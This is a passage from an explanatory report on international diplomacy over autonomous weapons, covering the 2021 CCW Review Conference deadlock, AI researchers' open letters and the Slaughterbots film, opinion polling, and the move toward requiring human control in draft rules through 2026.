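The objectors' other main argument was that the weapons had no agreed definition. Russia said that further progress would be difficult without one. It wanted a definition that allowed for future technology, made sense to scientists, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists, and balanced humanitarian concerns against defence needs. It also wanted to keep existing highly autonomous systems out of any special category. Russia, India and Israel insisted that the talks cover only "lethal" systems, but most delegations pointed out that a weapon can break the law without killing anyone.

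Autonomous weapons are hard to define. When France and Germany suggested separating fully from partially autonomous weapons, several delegations doubted that anyone could regulate by degree of autonomy. Chile replied that definitions could wait until treaty negotiations began. The laser protocol supports Chile's position, since its central definition was only six weeks old when negotiators adopted the text. Each government could decide for itself whether a proposed definition met Russia's conditions, so under the consensus rule, requiring agreement on a definition first could postpone negotiations indefinitely.

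### December 2021

The expert group's chair that year, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed a new mandate and a political declaration recording what governments agreed on. He asked delegates to embrace "constructive ambiguity", meaning wording loose enough for both sides to accept.

The argument over the mandate concerned a few words:

| Mandate | Task for the expert group |
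|---|---|
| Adopted in 2016 | "explore and agree on possible recommendations" |
| Added in 2019 | consider, clarify and possibly develop the existing framework of rules |
| Proposed by the chair, December 2021 | work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems" |
| Adopted on 17 December 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |

At the group's last session, from 2 to 8 December, India, Turkey and the United States called the draft declaration premature. The United States also worried that the word "instrument" implied a treaty. Russia, supported by India, wanted to renew the old mandate unchanged. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico thought that a declaration repeating the guiding principles would ignore everything the group had done since.

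Ray Acheson covered the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a founding member of the campaign. In *From “constructive ambiguity” to unambiguous destruction* (2021), Acheson reports that in the final hours Russia, Israel, India and the United States repeatedly asked the group to delete the sections on general commitments and the way forward. Under the consensus rule, their objections were enough to block those sections. The group could agree on only two sentences about its results: that it had considered various proposals "but no consensus was reached", and that the chair's summary was attached. The months of drafting went into that summary, which carried only the chair's authority.

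The Review Conference opened five days later. On 16 December, after private consultations, delegates received a compromise mandate. *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021) prints it in full. The group was to take account of "the example of existing protocols" and of "other options". The mandate required neither a new protocol nor a code of conduct, but supporters of a treaty could argue that the group's task included the first, and opponents could argue that it included the second.

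Austria told the conference that the logic of "something being better than nothing" was not very convincing, and Palestine said that delay gave weapons developers time, but neither blocked the text. Under the consensus rule, Austria had the same power to object as Russia but much less to gain from using it. The old mandate was expiring, so blocking the compromise might have left the expert group with no mandate, and the governments that wanted no treaty would have lost little.

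The United States defended the procedure, arguing that multilateralism meant governments "recognise divergences but stay committed to keep working until we can achieve consensus". The argument has some force, but it does not address the case of a government that intends never to agree.

On the last day delegates still had to decide how long the group would meet in 2022. Most wanted fifteen or twenty days, but Russia would accept no more than ten. Acheson's *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia* reports that the United States asked for two extra days and Russia dismissed its reasons as "artificial". Russia's delegates, supported by Cuba, kept repeating that "our position has not changed", and the conference settled on ten days. Spain asked why consensus should mean following the one delegation that disagreed with the rest.

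Switzerland delivered a protest that day for sixteen states, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*. They said governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom, and only when all other avenues are exhausted". Russia called its critics "very loud".

Accounts of who was to blame differ. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) lists the United States, Britain, India and Russia as the states that blocked the expert group. The Japan Times (2021) named Japan alongside the United States. Bruun records that many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle. The consensus rule makes it hard to be sure, because once one delegation has objected, others that agree can keep quiet and avoid criticism. Acheson noticed that other governments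 that shared Russia's view stayed silent on several of the issues it fought over.

### Why campaigners stayed in Geneva

Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed Review Conference. Campaigners against autonomous weapons went through two, in 2016 and 2021. Carpenter's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, published in World Politics Review shortly after the second, argued that the outcome was neither surprising nor a setback, because campaigners had always expected to get a treaty outside the CCW. A standalone treaty needs a government to host and pay for the negotiations. At the CCW, campaigners can look for that host, meet sympathetic diplomats and hear their opponents' arguments. A visible failure there can also discredit the governments that used their veto, which helps the campaign.

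If the purpose was recruitment, progress was slow. Carpenter points to the pandemic, which removed the corridor conversations and social events where campaigners win diplomats over. She also notes that campaigners had to argue from speculative harm and disagreed about what exactly was wrong with the weapons. Earlier pre-emptive bans, she adds, had a great power behind them, and she names Russia for the ban on blinding lasers, although Doswald-Beck's account points to the United States. No great power played that role for autonomous weapons.

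No middle-sized country took the place of Canada or Norway, either. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that Britain, which had supported the campaign to regulate arms transfers, opposed a ban on autonomous weapons in 2015, and that Norway stood aside from the talks. By November 2018, 28 countries had called for a ban, and 26 of them were associated with the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping mainly of developing countries. Many of them were chiefly concerned that the weapons would widen the military gap between rich and poor countries. That concern is serious, but none of their governments was prepared to run a treaty process.

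The campaign was also short of money and staff. Often the same activists were also campaigning on nuclear weapons and on explosives in populated areas. When asked in 2017 about Article 36's priorities, Boillot named those two subjects and not autonomous weapons. Wareham said funding was falling and the campaign was struggling to keep the people it needed.

Supporters of a treaty also stayed in the CCW to keep the great powers in the talks. Autonomous weapons looked likely to matter far more to armies than landmines had, and the states investing most in them could ignore a treaty they had not helped write. Russia used this argument to defend the forum, where it had a veto. In a later statement, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the expert group "brings together all key States" working on the technology and that moving the talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. The presence of those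 states was the best reason to use the CCW, but it also prevented the forum from producing a treaty.

By December 2021 campaigners thought the drawbacks of staying in Geneva were too great. Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* that a process outside the Geneva talks looked like the only way to make real progress. Carpenter predicted that governments would next meet about such a treaty somewhere else. But the expert group met in Geneva again in March 2022, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). No government had yet offered to host negotiations elsewhere.

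### Where states stood at the end of 2021

More governments were asking for a treaty than when the expert group began. Stop Killer Robots counted 68 in favour of a legal instrument, compared with the 28 that had called for a ban three years earlier. Part of the increase probably reflects a more modest demand, since a legal instrument could regulate some weapons and ban only others. Six countries, including Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, formed a group in 2021 that grew to thirteen by the end of the year. The ICRC, which had held back at the start, recommended binding rules in May 2021 and repeated the appeal on the last day of the Review Conference (ICRC, 2021).

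Counts that include blocs of countries are less reliable. Bruun lists the whole African Union and the Non-Aligned Movement among the supporters of a binding instrument, which gives a far higher total. But India, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, opposed a treaty when it spoke for itself. Bruun also lists China, though Human Rights Watch found no clear Chinese position that autumn on whether existing law was enough.

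A few wealthier countries were becoming possible leaders. Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister called for new law, and the incoming governments of Germany and Norway promised to act. These governments had changed what they said but had not yet given anything up.

Among the main objectors, the United States offered a code of conduct and Russia was willing to consider a non-binding manual, but neither would accept a negotiating mandate. Bruun judged that most states' views on regulation had not changed during 2021, although they explained them in more detail. There was no sign that the talks had slowed any weapons programme. Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* said that Russia and the United States both had ambitious plans to add autonomous weapons to their arsenals.

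## Scientists' open letters, a viral film and public opinion

In July 2015, between the second and third informal meetings in Geneva, AI researchers published an open letter asking for a ban on some autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales announced it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. FLI organised the letter, and GBH (2015), a Boston public broadcaster, credited Russell with the idea. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, soon counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people among the signatories. Tegmark (2015) lists 14 current or past presidents of the field's professional associations among them. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed. The total has since passed 34,000.

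The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" left room for defensive systems such as Phalanx, and the letter also excluded cruise missiles and piloted drones. The signatories did not oppose military AI in general. Walsh suggested in Communications of the ACM that software could help identify targets while a person decided whether to fire, which might prevent mistakes like the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

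### The arms-race argument

The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years. Unlike nuclear weapons, these would need no expensive or scarce materials, so if one major power pushed ahead with them, others would follow and mass production would make them cheap. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group. The researchers also feared that others would tarnish their field by building such weapons and provoke a public backlash against AI.

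Human Rights Watch's lawyers had started with a different worry, that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers. Better machines weaken that argument but strengthen the researchers' case, because a drone that reliably recognises people is a better tool for an assassin. Russell noticed the difference early. He told the technology company Zeta Alpha in an interview that he had written back to Human Rights Watch to say he didn't really agree with its arguments but wanted a ban anyway. He had bought his children inch-wide radio-controlled quadcopters for about $2.50 each, and he reasoned that if nobody has to find the target or steer, a few people can launch enormous swarms, which amount to weapons of mass destruction.

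This argument might appeal to a great power, because the spread of cheap weapons threatens strong states too. The Pentagon had given a similar reason for banning blinding lasers. But fear of an arms race is also a reason to build the weapons before a rival does. In a statement reprinted with Sauer's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), the US deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except where events move faster than human reactions. He added that it might face a competitor more willing to delegate that authority and would have to decide how to compete.

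Robert Trager, a political scientist who works on AI governance, replied to Russell in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*. He suggested non-proliferation instead of a ban, because the major powers do not agree to give up militarily important technology. Non-proliferation would address Russell's fear of terrorists with swarms. It would not satisfy people who think that no machine should decide to kill, and it would formalise the military gap between rich and poor countries that worried many of the governments calling for a ban.

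### The founders' letter and the 2018 pledge

In August 2017 Walsh released a second letter, signed this time by company founders. IEEE Spectrum counted 116 of them from 26 countries. Musk and Hassabis signed again, and the list included founders from China, India and Russia. The founders had planned for the letter to coincide with the first meeting of the CCW's expert group, but the UN had cancelled it because a few states had not paid their contributions. They regretted the delay and urged governments to work twice as hard at the rescheduled meeting in November.

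The founders' request was much vaguer than the researchers' had been. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders asked states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", without using the word "ban". The accompanying press release did call for a ban, a difference that Fortune (2017) pointed out. The vague wording probably made it easier for executives to sign. It also allowed a government to welcome the letter and still oppose a treaty.

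In July 2018 FLI published a pledge for people who might be asked to build the weapons. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and they called on governments to pass laws against them. More than 160 organisations, including Google DeepMind, and about 2,400 individuals signed. Unlike the letters, the pledge required something of its signatories, but it included no way to check whether they kept their word. A defence ministry could also hire a company that had not signed.

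### Slaughterbots

Unlike campaigners against landmines, opponents of autonomous weapons had no victims to photograph, so in November 2017 FLI released a film showing fictional victims.

*Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes. The head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, demonstrates on stage a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and sets off a small explosive charge against the skull. Simulated news footage then shows swarms of the drones killing US senators and student protesters. FLI also made a website for the company. Campaigners showed the film in Geneva during the expert group's first meeting, and by early December it had hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube, according to Crowder (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

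Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons before joining the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was the film's most careful critic. He accepted that the technology existed. But in an article excerpted by CNAS (2017) he called the film "very much science fiction" and complained that its slick production hid "leaps of logic". Mind Matters (2018) reprints his list of four things a viewer has to assume:

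- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them will exist;
- governments will be unable to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists will be capable of large coordinated attacks.

Scharre judged these assumptions "questionable, at best". He also observed that terrorists could already get the basic technology. This weakens the film as an argument for a treaty, which would bind governments but not terrorists with hobby drones. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues answered him point by point. Their best available reply is that a terrorist can arm one drone in a garage, but making thousands of identical ones takes a factory, which governments can close. A treaty could therefore matter even if it stopped no individual attack. This reply still depends on the first assumption Scharre questioned, that without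 a treaty some government would order the factory to start production.

Others objected to the tone. Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth warned in The Conversation of "panic and distress". The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* dismissed the film as sensationalist and argued that governments should concentrate on developing these weapons lawfully. Christopher Ford, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, took a similar line on the wider campaign in his April 2020 paper *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, which urged readers to resist "sensationalized simplifications".

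The film was also a poor fit for its venue. Delegates in Geneva were discussing how armies should behave in war, but the film shows unidentified attackers killing politicians and students in their own country.

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young reported in 2018 that, in a US survey experiment, people who had watched more films about menacing armed robots were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the heaviest consumers of science fiction were the most opposed. This association does not show that the films changed minds. People who already distrust armed robots may enjoy films about them, or science fiction fans may differ from other people in some other way.

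FLI announced the sequel, *if human: kill()*, on 13 December 2021, the day the Sixth Review Conference opened in Geneva (Jones 2021, *Special Newsletter*). The conference ended four days later without a negotiating mandate.

### What people tell pollsters

Campaigners hoped opinion polls would put pressure on elected governments and support a legal argument. Under the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899, people remain protected by "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Campaigners argue that if most people find autonomous weapons abhorrent, the weapons may already be unlawful.

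Advocacy groups have therefore paid for most of the polls. Stop Killer Robots commissioned the market research company Ipsos in 2018 (*Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*) and again for a survey that ended in January 2021 (*Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021)). Between those two polls, it paid YouGov to survey ten European countries, as Human Rights Watch (2019) reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's model. FLI hired the survey firm Dynata for a poll that Løvold (2026) described in October in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation is an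 exception.

| Poll | Paid for by | Respondents | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, late 2018 | Stop Killer Robots | 18,795 adults in 26 countries | How do you feel about the use of these weapons in war? | 61% opposed |
| YouGov, October 2019 | Stop Killer Robots | Adults in ten European countries | Should your country work towards an international ban? | 73% yes |
| Ipsos, November 2020 to January 2021 | Stop Killer Robots | 20,505 adults in 28 countries | Same as 2018 | 61% opposed, 21% in favour |
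| Maryland, July to August 2025 | University programme | 1,202 US adults | Should a treaty ban these weapons? | Majorities in both parties in favour |
| Morning Consult, March 2026 | ARI | 2,200 US adults | Should AI weapons ever decide alone to take a life? | 57% no, 29% yes |
| Dynata, published October 2026 | FLI | Britain, France and Germany | Do you support a treaty to control the use of AI weapons? | 94% of British respondents in favour |

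Ipsos worded its question fairly neutrally. It told people that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and that these differ from present-day drones. Then it asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Ipsos did not mention whether an enemy had the weapons or whether they would save soldiers' lives.

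Those details matter a great deal. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who had studied the campaign's chances with Julia Macdonald, published two US survey experiments in 2016 that compared people's answers to different scenarios. Respondents became significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that earlier polls had measured opinion without context, and that nobody should claim to know the public conscience from them. His finding is a problem for the 2015 letter in particular, because a warning that rivals are about to build these weapons is one of the things that increased support for developing them.

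Small changes in wording also shift the numbers. In the ARI poll, 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. When the same people were asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to kill, only 57% said no, and 29% said yes. Since 75 and 29 add up to more than 100, some people gave both answers.

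The 94% figure for Britain needs the same care. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 56% of British respondents opposed using autonomous weapons. Løvold rightly calls the two results consistent, but the newer one is about a treaty "to control" the weapons. People who would be happy for the British army to have them under strict rules could say yes, as could people who want other countries to be held back.

Opinion is also less settled than the steady worldwide average of 61% opposition suggests. Between 2018 and 2020, opposition fell from 74% to 65% in South Korea and from 60% to 53% in China, according to figures published by Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2021). Ipsos interviewed only about 500 South Koreans, so some of the drop there may be due to chance, and its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the general population. In India, 56% supported using the weapons. In France,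 47% opposed them and 30% had no opinion.

People who opposed the weapons in 2020 gave reasons that had little to do with the researchers' letter. The most common, cited by 66%, was that machines should not be allowed to kill, a moral objection that Russell had set aside. Smaller shares worried that the weapons would be unaccountable (53%), feared technical failures (42%) or thought the weapons would be illegal (24%).

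Few people seem to hold these views strongly enough to act on them. On 16 October 2026, the month of the 94% poll, a British citizen opened a petition on Parliament's website for a binding treaty (Bailey, *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*). By early November it had 212 of the 10,000 signatures needed for a government reply. An unpublicised petition is a poor measure of public feeling, but a minister deciding whether to upset Washington would distinguish between approval in a survey and votes lost over the issue.

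### Did governments respond?

The open letters came too late to put autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda. In a reply to Russell in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), a former UN High Representative for Disarmament recalled meeting Christof Heyns soon after his 2013 report and drawing governments' attention to it. The CCW took up the subject that November, twenty months before the Buenos Aires letter. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), credits AI researchers with important roles in getting campaign groups and the UN interested. That is fair if it refers to Noel Sharkey and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, who had been working on the issue since 2009, but it can't refer to the people who signed the 2015 letter.

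The letters did bring publicity. Sauer noted in 2016 that autonomous weapons had attracted wide media coverage, particularly since the letter. The number of states calling for a ban also rose, from 14 in October 2016 to 19 by the time of the founders' letter and 28 by November 2018. But most of the 28 belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, many of whose members had their own reasons for wanting a ban. Good evidence that the scientists contributed to the rise would be an official saying so, but the clearest official traces of the letters are much more modest. A copy of the founders' letter, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, is among the Dutch state's official publications, apparently as an annex to parliamentary papers. In 2021 the Netherlands was nonetheless among the states that called the ICRC's proposed limits legally unworkable.

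Britain is the best place to look for an effect, because campaigners had almost everything they could ask for there. DeepMind's founders had signed the 2017 letter, and Parliament invited Russell to give evidence. He told a committee that Britain's promise never to develop autonomous weapons relied on an unusually demanding definition, so the country was "not denying itself anything except for weapons that may never exist" (UK Parliament transcript). The committee's chair asked whether Britain might become a victim of pedantry. The government was still not persuaded to back a treaty. Asked in October 2024 whether ministers supported one, the defence ministry referred to the existing Geneva mandate. When France, Germany and forty other states later declared the draft rules ready for negotiation, Britain stayed silent (Article 36, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*).

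In his own account, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons: An Education*, Russell (2022) takes care to reassure the armed forces that he is not against all military AI, some of which could help to detect surprise attacks, and that he is not condemning defence research. This made him a credible witness but gave him nothing to bargain with.

Polls had no more visible effect on the states that mattered most. In November 2018 Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States refused to negotiate a treaty. Amnesty International pointed out that most respondents in Russia and South Korea, and 52% in the United States, opposed autonomous weapons. Public opinion can hardly have constrained Russia's government, but the American and South Korean governments face elections and also refused.

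WeMove Europe's *Stop Killer Robots* (2026), a petition to European leaders, rests on the belief that governments "won't move unless they feel the public behind them". The 2019 YouGov survey offers a rough test. A large majority across its ten countries wanted a ban, but none of their governments was then seeking new international law. By October 2026, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states proposing a negotiating mandate, and Norway was calling for a strong one. These governments went further than making speeches about human control, since drafting a mandate and lobbying for it takes diplomatic effort. Still, only some of the ten governments became leaders, and it took seven years. Public support may have made that step safe to take, but it does not explain why Belgium took it and Hungary did not.

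FLI's role has changed more than that of any government it set out to persuade. It began by collecting signatures, and in September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC and the UN human rights office, where ministers called for negotiations to start in November (Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026)). However, ministers who attend such an event mostly agree with FLI already.

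Scientists did get quick results when they could withhold their work. In April 2018 about fifty researchers announced a boycott of all work with KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because it had opened a centre with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on autonomous weapons. Belfield argues from this and from technology workers' protests the same year that ignoring AI specialists hurt employers, because the specialists were scarce and expensive to replace. He thought this scarcity gave them something like a veto over American military AI, since neither the government nor the companies could proceed without them. Belfield belonged to the community he was describing. He also thought that the campaign against autonomous weapons had prospects like those of the landmine campaign at a similar stage. That was generous even in 2020, because seven years after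 its launch the campaign had no host government, whereas the landmine campaigners had a signed treaty after five.

He was less sure how long the specialists' power would last. Universities were training many more of them, and a larger workforce whose members had not all spent their early careers at the same few conferences might not agree about military work.

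## From banning a weapon to requiring human control

The researchers' July 2015 letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The ban was then the campaign's main demand, and the phrase about control only defined which weapons it would cover. By 2026 most supporters of a treaty, including the campaigners, wanted it to require human control over all autonomous weapons and ban only a few kinds outright.

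### Why the total ban lost ground

In its 2012 report, Human Rights Watch called on governments to prohibit the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons". The term covered weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement, as well as weapons whose human supervisors have too little time or information to really supervise them.

The word "fully" made the demand easy to accept but meaningless, because a government could support a ban while reserving the term for machines that nobody was building, as Russell accused Britain of doing. China defined the term most narrowly. Its April 2018 position paper for the expert group gave autonomous weapons five characteristics: they are lethal, no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions or targets, and they learn from their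 surroundings until their abilities exceed what people expected. No commander would want such a weapon, since it might attack his own troops, and adding an off switch would take it outside the definition. That month China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, but under its definition the ban would have required it to give up almost nothing.

A broad reading, by contrast, would outlaw defences such as Phalanx and Patriot, which many armed forces already rely on. In late 2019 the campaign published an outline treaty that avoided both problems. It combined a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force with bans on inherently unacceptable weapons, such as those that target people, and rules to keep the remaining weapons under control.

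Human Rights Watch made the same change. In a report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, covered by Common Dreams, it called on governments to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons and assessed them against six principles of human rights law. In a statement to the expert group on 1 September 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2026), Bonnie Docherty, the lead author of the 2012 report, welcomed the draft's "structure of prohibitions and regulations" and urged states to adopt it as it stood or in a stronger form.

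The demand for human control let governments that owned autonomous air defences support a treaty. But governments now had to agree on how much control was enough, which gave opponents much more wording to dispute than a simple ban would have.

### Control or judgement

Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that almost everyone objects to a machine using force with no human control, and that someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, knowing nothing else about the situation, does not control the weapon in any useful sense either. Article 36 added "meaningful" to exclude the second case. In a 2016 paper, it said such control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, time for a person to judge and intervene, and someone to hold accountable.

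The United States uses its own wording in a Pentagon directive, which since 2012 has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise this judgement entirely before launch, for example by deciding to send a munition to hunt for radars in a particular area. The Pentagon decides what level is appropriate, and this varies with the weapon and the mission. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

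American diplomats avoided the word "control", arguing in a 2018 working paper that what matters is whether a weapon carries out its commander's intentions, and that automation can help it do so. A homing missile is more likely than an unguided shell to hit the tank an officer chose, although nobody steers the missile. This is a good argument against treating control as manual steering, but it works less well when the officer has chosen no particular tank and the machine finds one.

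The expert group's draft combined Washington's term, "judgment", with the campaigners' term, "control", but dropped "meaningful". A Reuters report from March 2026, carried by ThePrint, quoted the resulting phrase as "context appropriate human judgment and control". "Context appropriate" makes the degree of control depend on the circumstances, without saying how much any circumstance requires. Campaigners noticed the change, and the side events that UNODA (2026) lists for the September session include one on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

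### Four arguments for a rule

#### Civilians

Campaigners originally relied most on the argument that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer agreed in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that existing and foreseeable software could not do this, but they thought the argument was a poor foundation for a ban. It weakens if the technology improves, and it implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as they spare everyone else. It could also lead governments to settle for partial limits, such as allowing the weapons at sea or in zones with few civilians.

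A newer version of the argument depends less on how accurately machines recognise targets. In August 2026 the ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A munition programmed to attack that bus could recognise it perfectly and still kill civilians if the bus had returned to ordinary service after launch. The ICRC also found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not risk killing wounded or surrendering soldiers. Better sensors might reduce these risks, but limiting how long a weapon may search or which objects it may attack would reduce them even with current sensors.

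#### Dignity

Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to lead with human dignity. They argued that a machine that selects and kills someone, soldier or civilian, treats that person as a data point and cannot understand what taking a life means. As with Asaro's version of the argument, making the weapon more accurate would not meet this objection.

They considered the objection that a person is just as dead whether killed by a human or a machine. They answered that the difference matters to the person dying, who has a right to be recognized as a human being, and even more to the society that does the killing, which loses touch with humanitarian norms if none of its members carries the moral burden. They conceded that dignity has no agreed definition, but noted that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are vague too, and that the law of war relies on both.

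Older weapons are harder for the dignity argument to deal with. A gunner who shells a map reference does not decide about any individual, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. A defender of the argument can accept that mines are wrong for the same reason as autonomous weapons, or can say that the gunner at least decides to kill in that place at that moment. If the defender says the second, an officer who sends an autonomous munition into a small area for ten minutes seems much like the gunner. The dignity argument therefore strongly supports banning weapons that search for people over long periods, but gives little reason to restrict a weapon that attacks an unmanned radar.

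*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that reportedly killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut in 2024. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets. He said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If no civilians were nearby, the argument about civilians gives little reason to object to the attack, but the argument from dignity still applies in full.

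The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president have since adopted similar language. In an August 2026 appeal reported by Fortune (2026), they warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", machines targeting humans, but they did not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

#### Accountability

The law of war places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that laws written for human decisions fit badly with systems that adapt to their surroundings in ways their users cannot follow. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so if a munition destroys a clinic, the commander who launched it in good faith and the programmer may both be innocent of any crime.

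Opponents of new rules reply that the person who orders the attack is responsible, as with any weapon. The state also remains liable for what its forces do. Similar gaps in responsibility already occur without autonomy. After the crew of the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the United States paid compensation to the victims' families, but no court convicted anyone. Autonomy could make such cases routine and leave investigators unable to find out why the weapon fired. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group in March that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

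This argument has gained the widest formal acceptance of the four. All the CCW's parties agree that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but they disagree about whether states must design their weapons to keep the records an investigator would need.

#### Arms races

The AI researchers' fear that cheap weapons will spread does not depend on how well machines recognise civilians or on any view about dignity. The ICRC shares part of this fear, warning that armed groups could acquire weapons designed to attack people, or that police forces could use them outside war.

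This argument fits the CCW poorly. Most of the law of war governs how armies attack, but slowing an arms race requires limits on what states manufacture, stockpile and sell. The states in the race would have to consent to those limits.

### From guiding principles to draft rules

The eleven guiding principles of 2019 committed states to very little. They affirmed existing law and human responsibility, and advised governments to guard against hacking and theft by terrorists, assess risks during design, avoid describing weapons as if they were human, and protect civilian technology from interference. They stated that human-machine interaction "may take various forms" and did not ban any weapon. Ten of the principles dated from 2018, and Rosert and Sauer noted that half of those were legal in nature and none mentioned dignity.

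In May 2021 the ICRC recommended rules that went well beyond existing law. It proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force against people. For all others it wanted limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also suggested using them only where there are no civilians or civilian property, under human supervisors able to intervene and switch them off.

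Many governments then adopted the two-tier approach, but they disagreed widely about what it should prohibit. In 2022 France, Germany and several other European states proposed to outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Japan and others submitted draft articles with the same two parts, but their prohibitions covered weapons that existing law already forbade. A government could therefore endorse the two-tier approach and still oppose any new ban.

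#### The expert group's draft

The chair of the GGE on LAWS, In den Bosch, introduced his draft in 2024. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version included a ban on systems operating without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 version dropped that ban and instead described such control as "needed" to ensure that the use of the weapons complies with the law.

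The same draft forbade using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot be used in line with the law of war. These prohibitions restate existing law. Another clause banned using autonomous weapons where an attacker cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, which brought the draft closer to the ICRC's first proposed ban.

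Most of the draft's practical detail was in its measures for keeping control. States "should" limit the types of target, the length and area of an operation and the number of attacks a system may carry out by itself. They should prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning in real time, and ensure that someone can deactivate it or that it disables itself. The draft also included steps against biased data, although Russia and the United States had considered such recommendations premature in 2021. The word "should" made these measures advice, though a future treaty could make them binding.

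The draft became both stronger and weaker during 2026. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants in January complained that predictability, traceability and reliability were missing from the draft. The July version required all three, plus explainability. But according to the ICRC, it dropped a limit in earlier versions that confined autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

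The ICRC proposed restoring that limit. It also proposed banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an antipersonnel mine. It did not make its support conditional on either proposal, and it called the July text a strong enough basis for negotiations.

### The elements of September 2026

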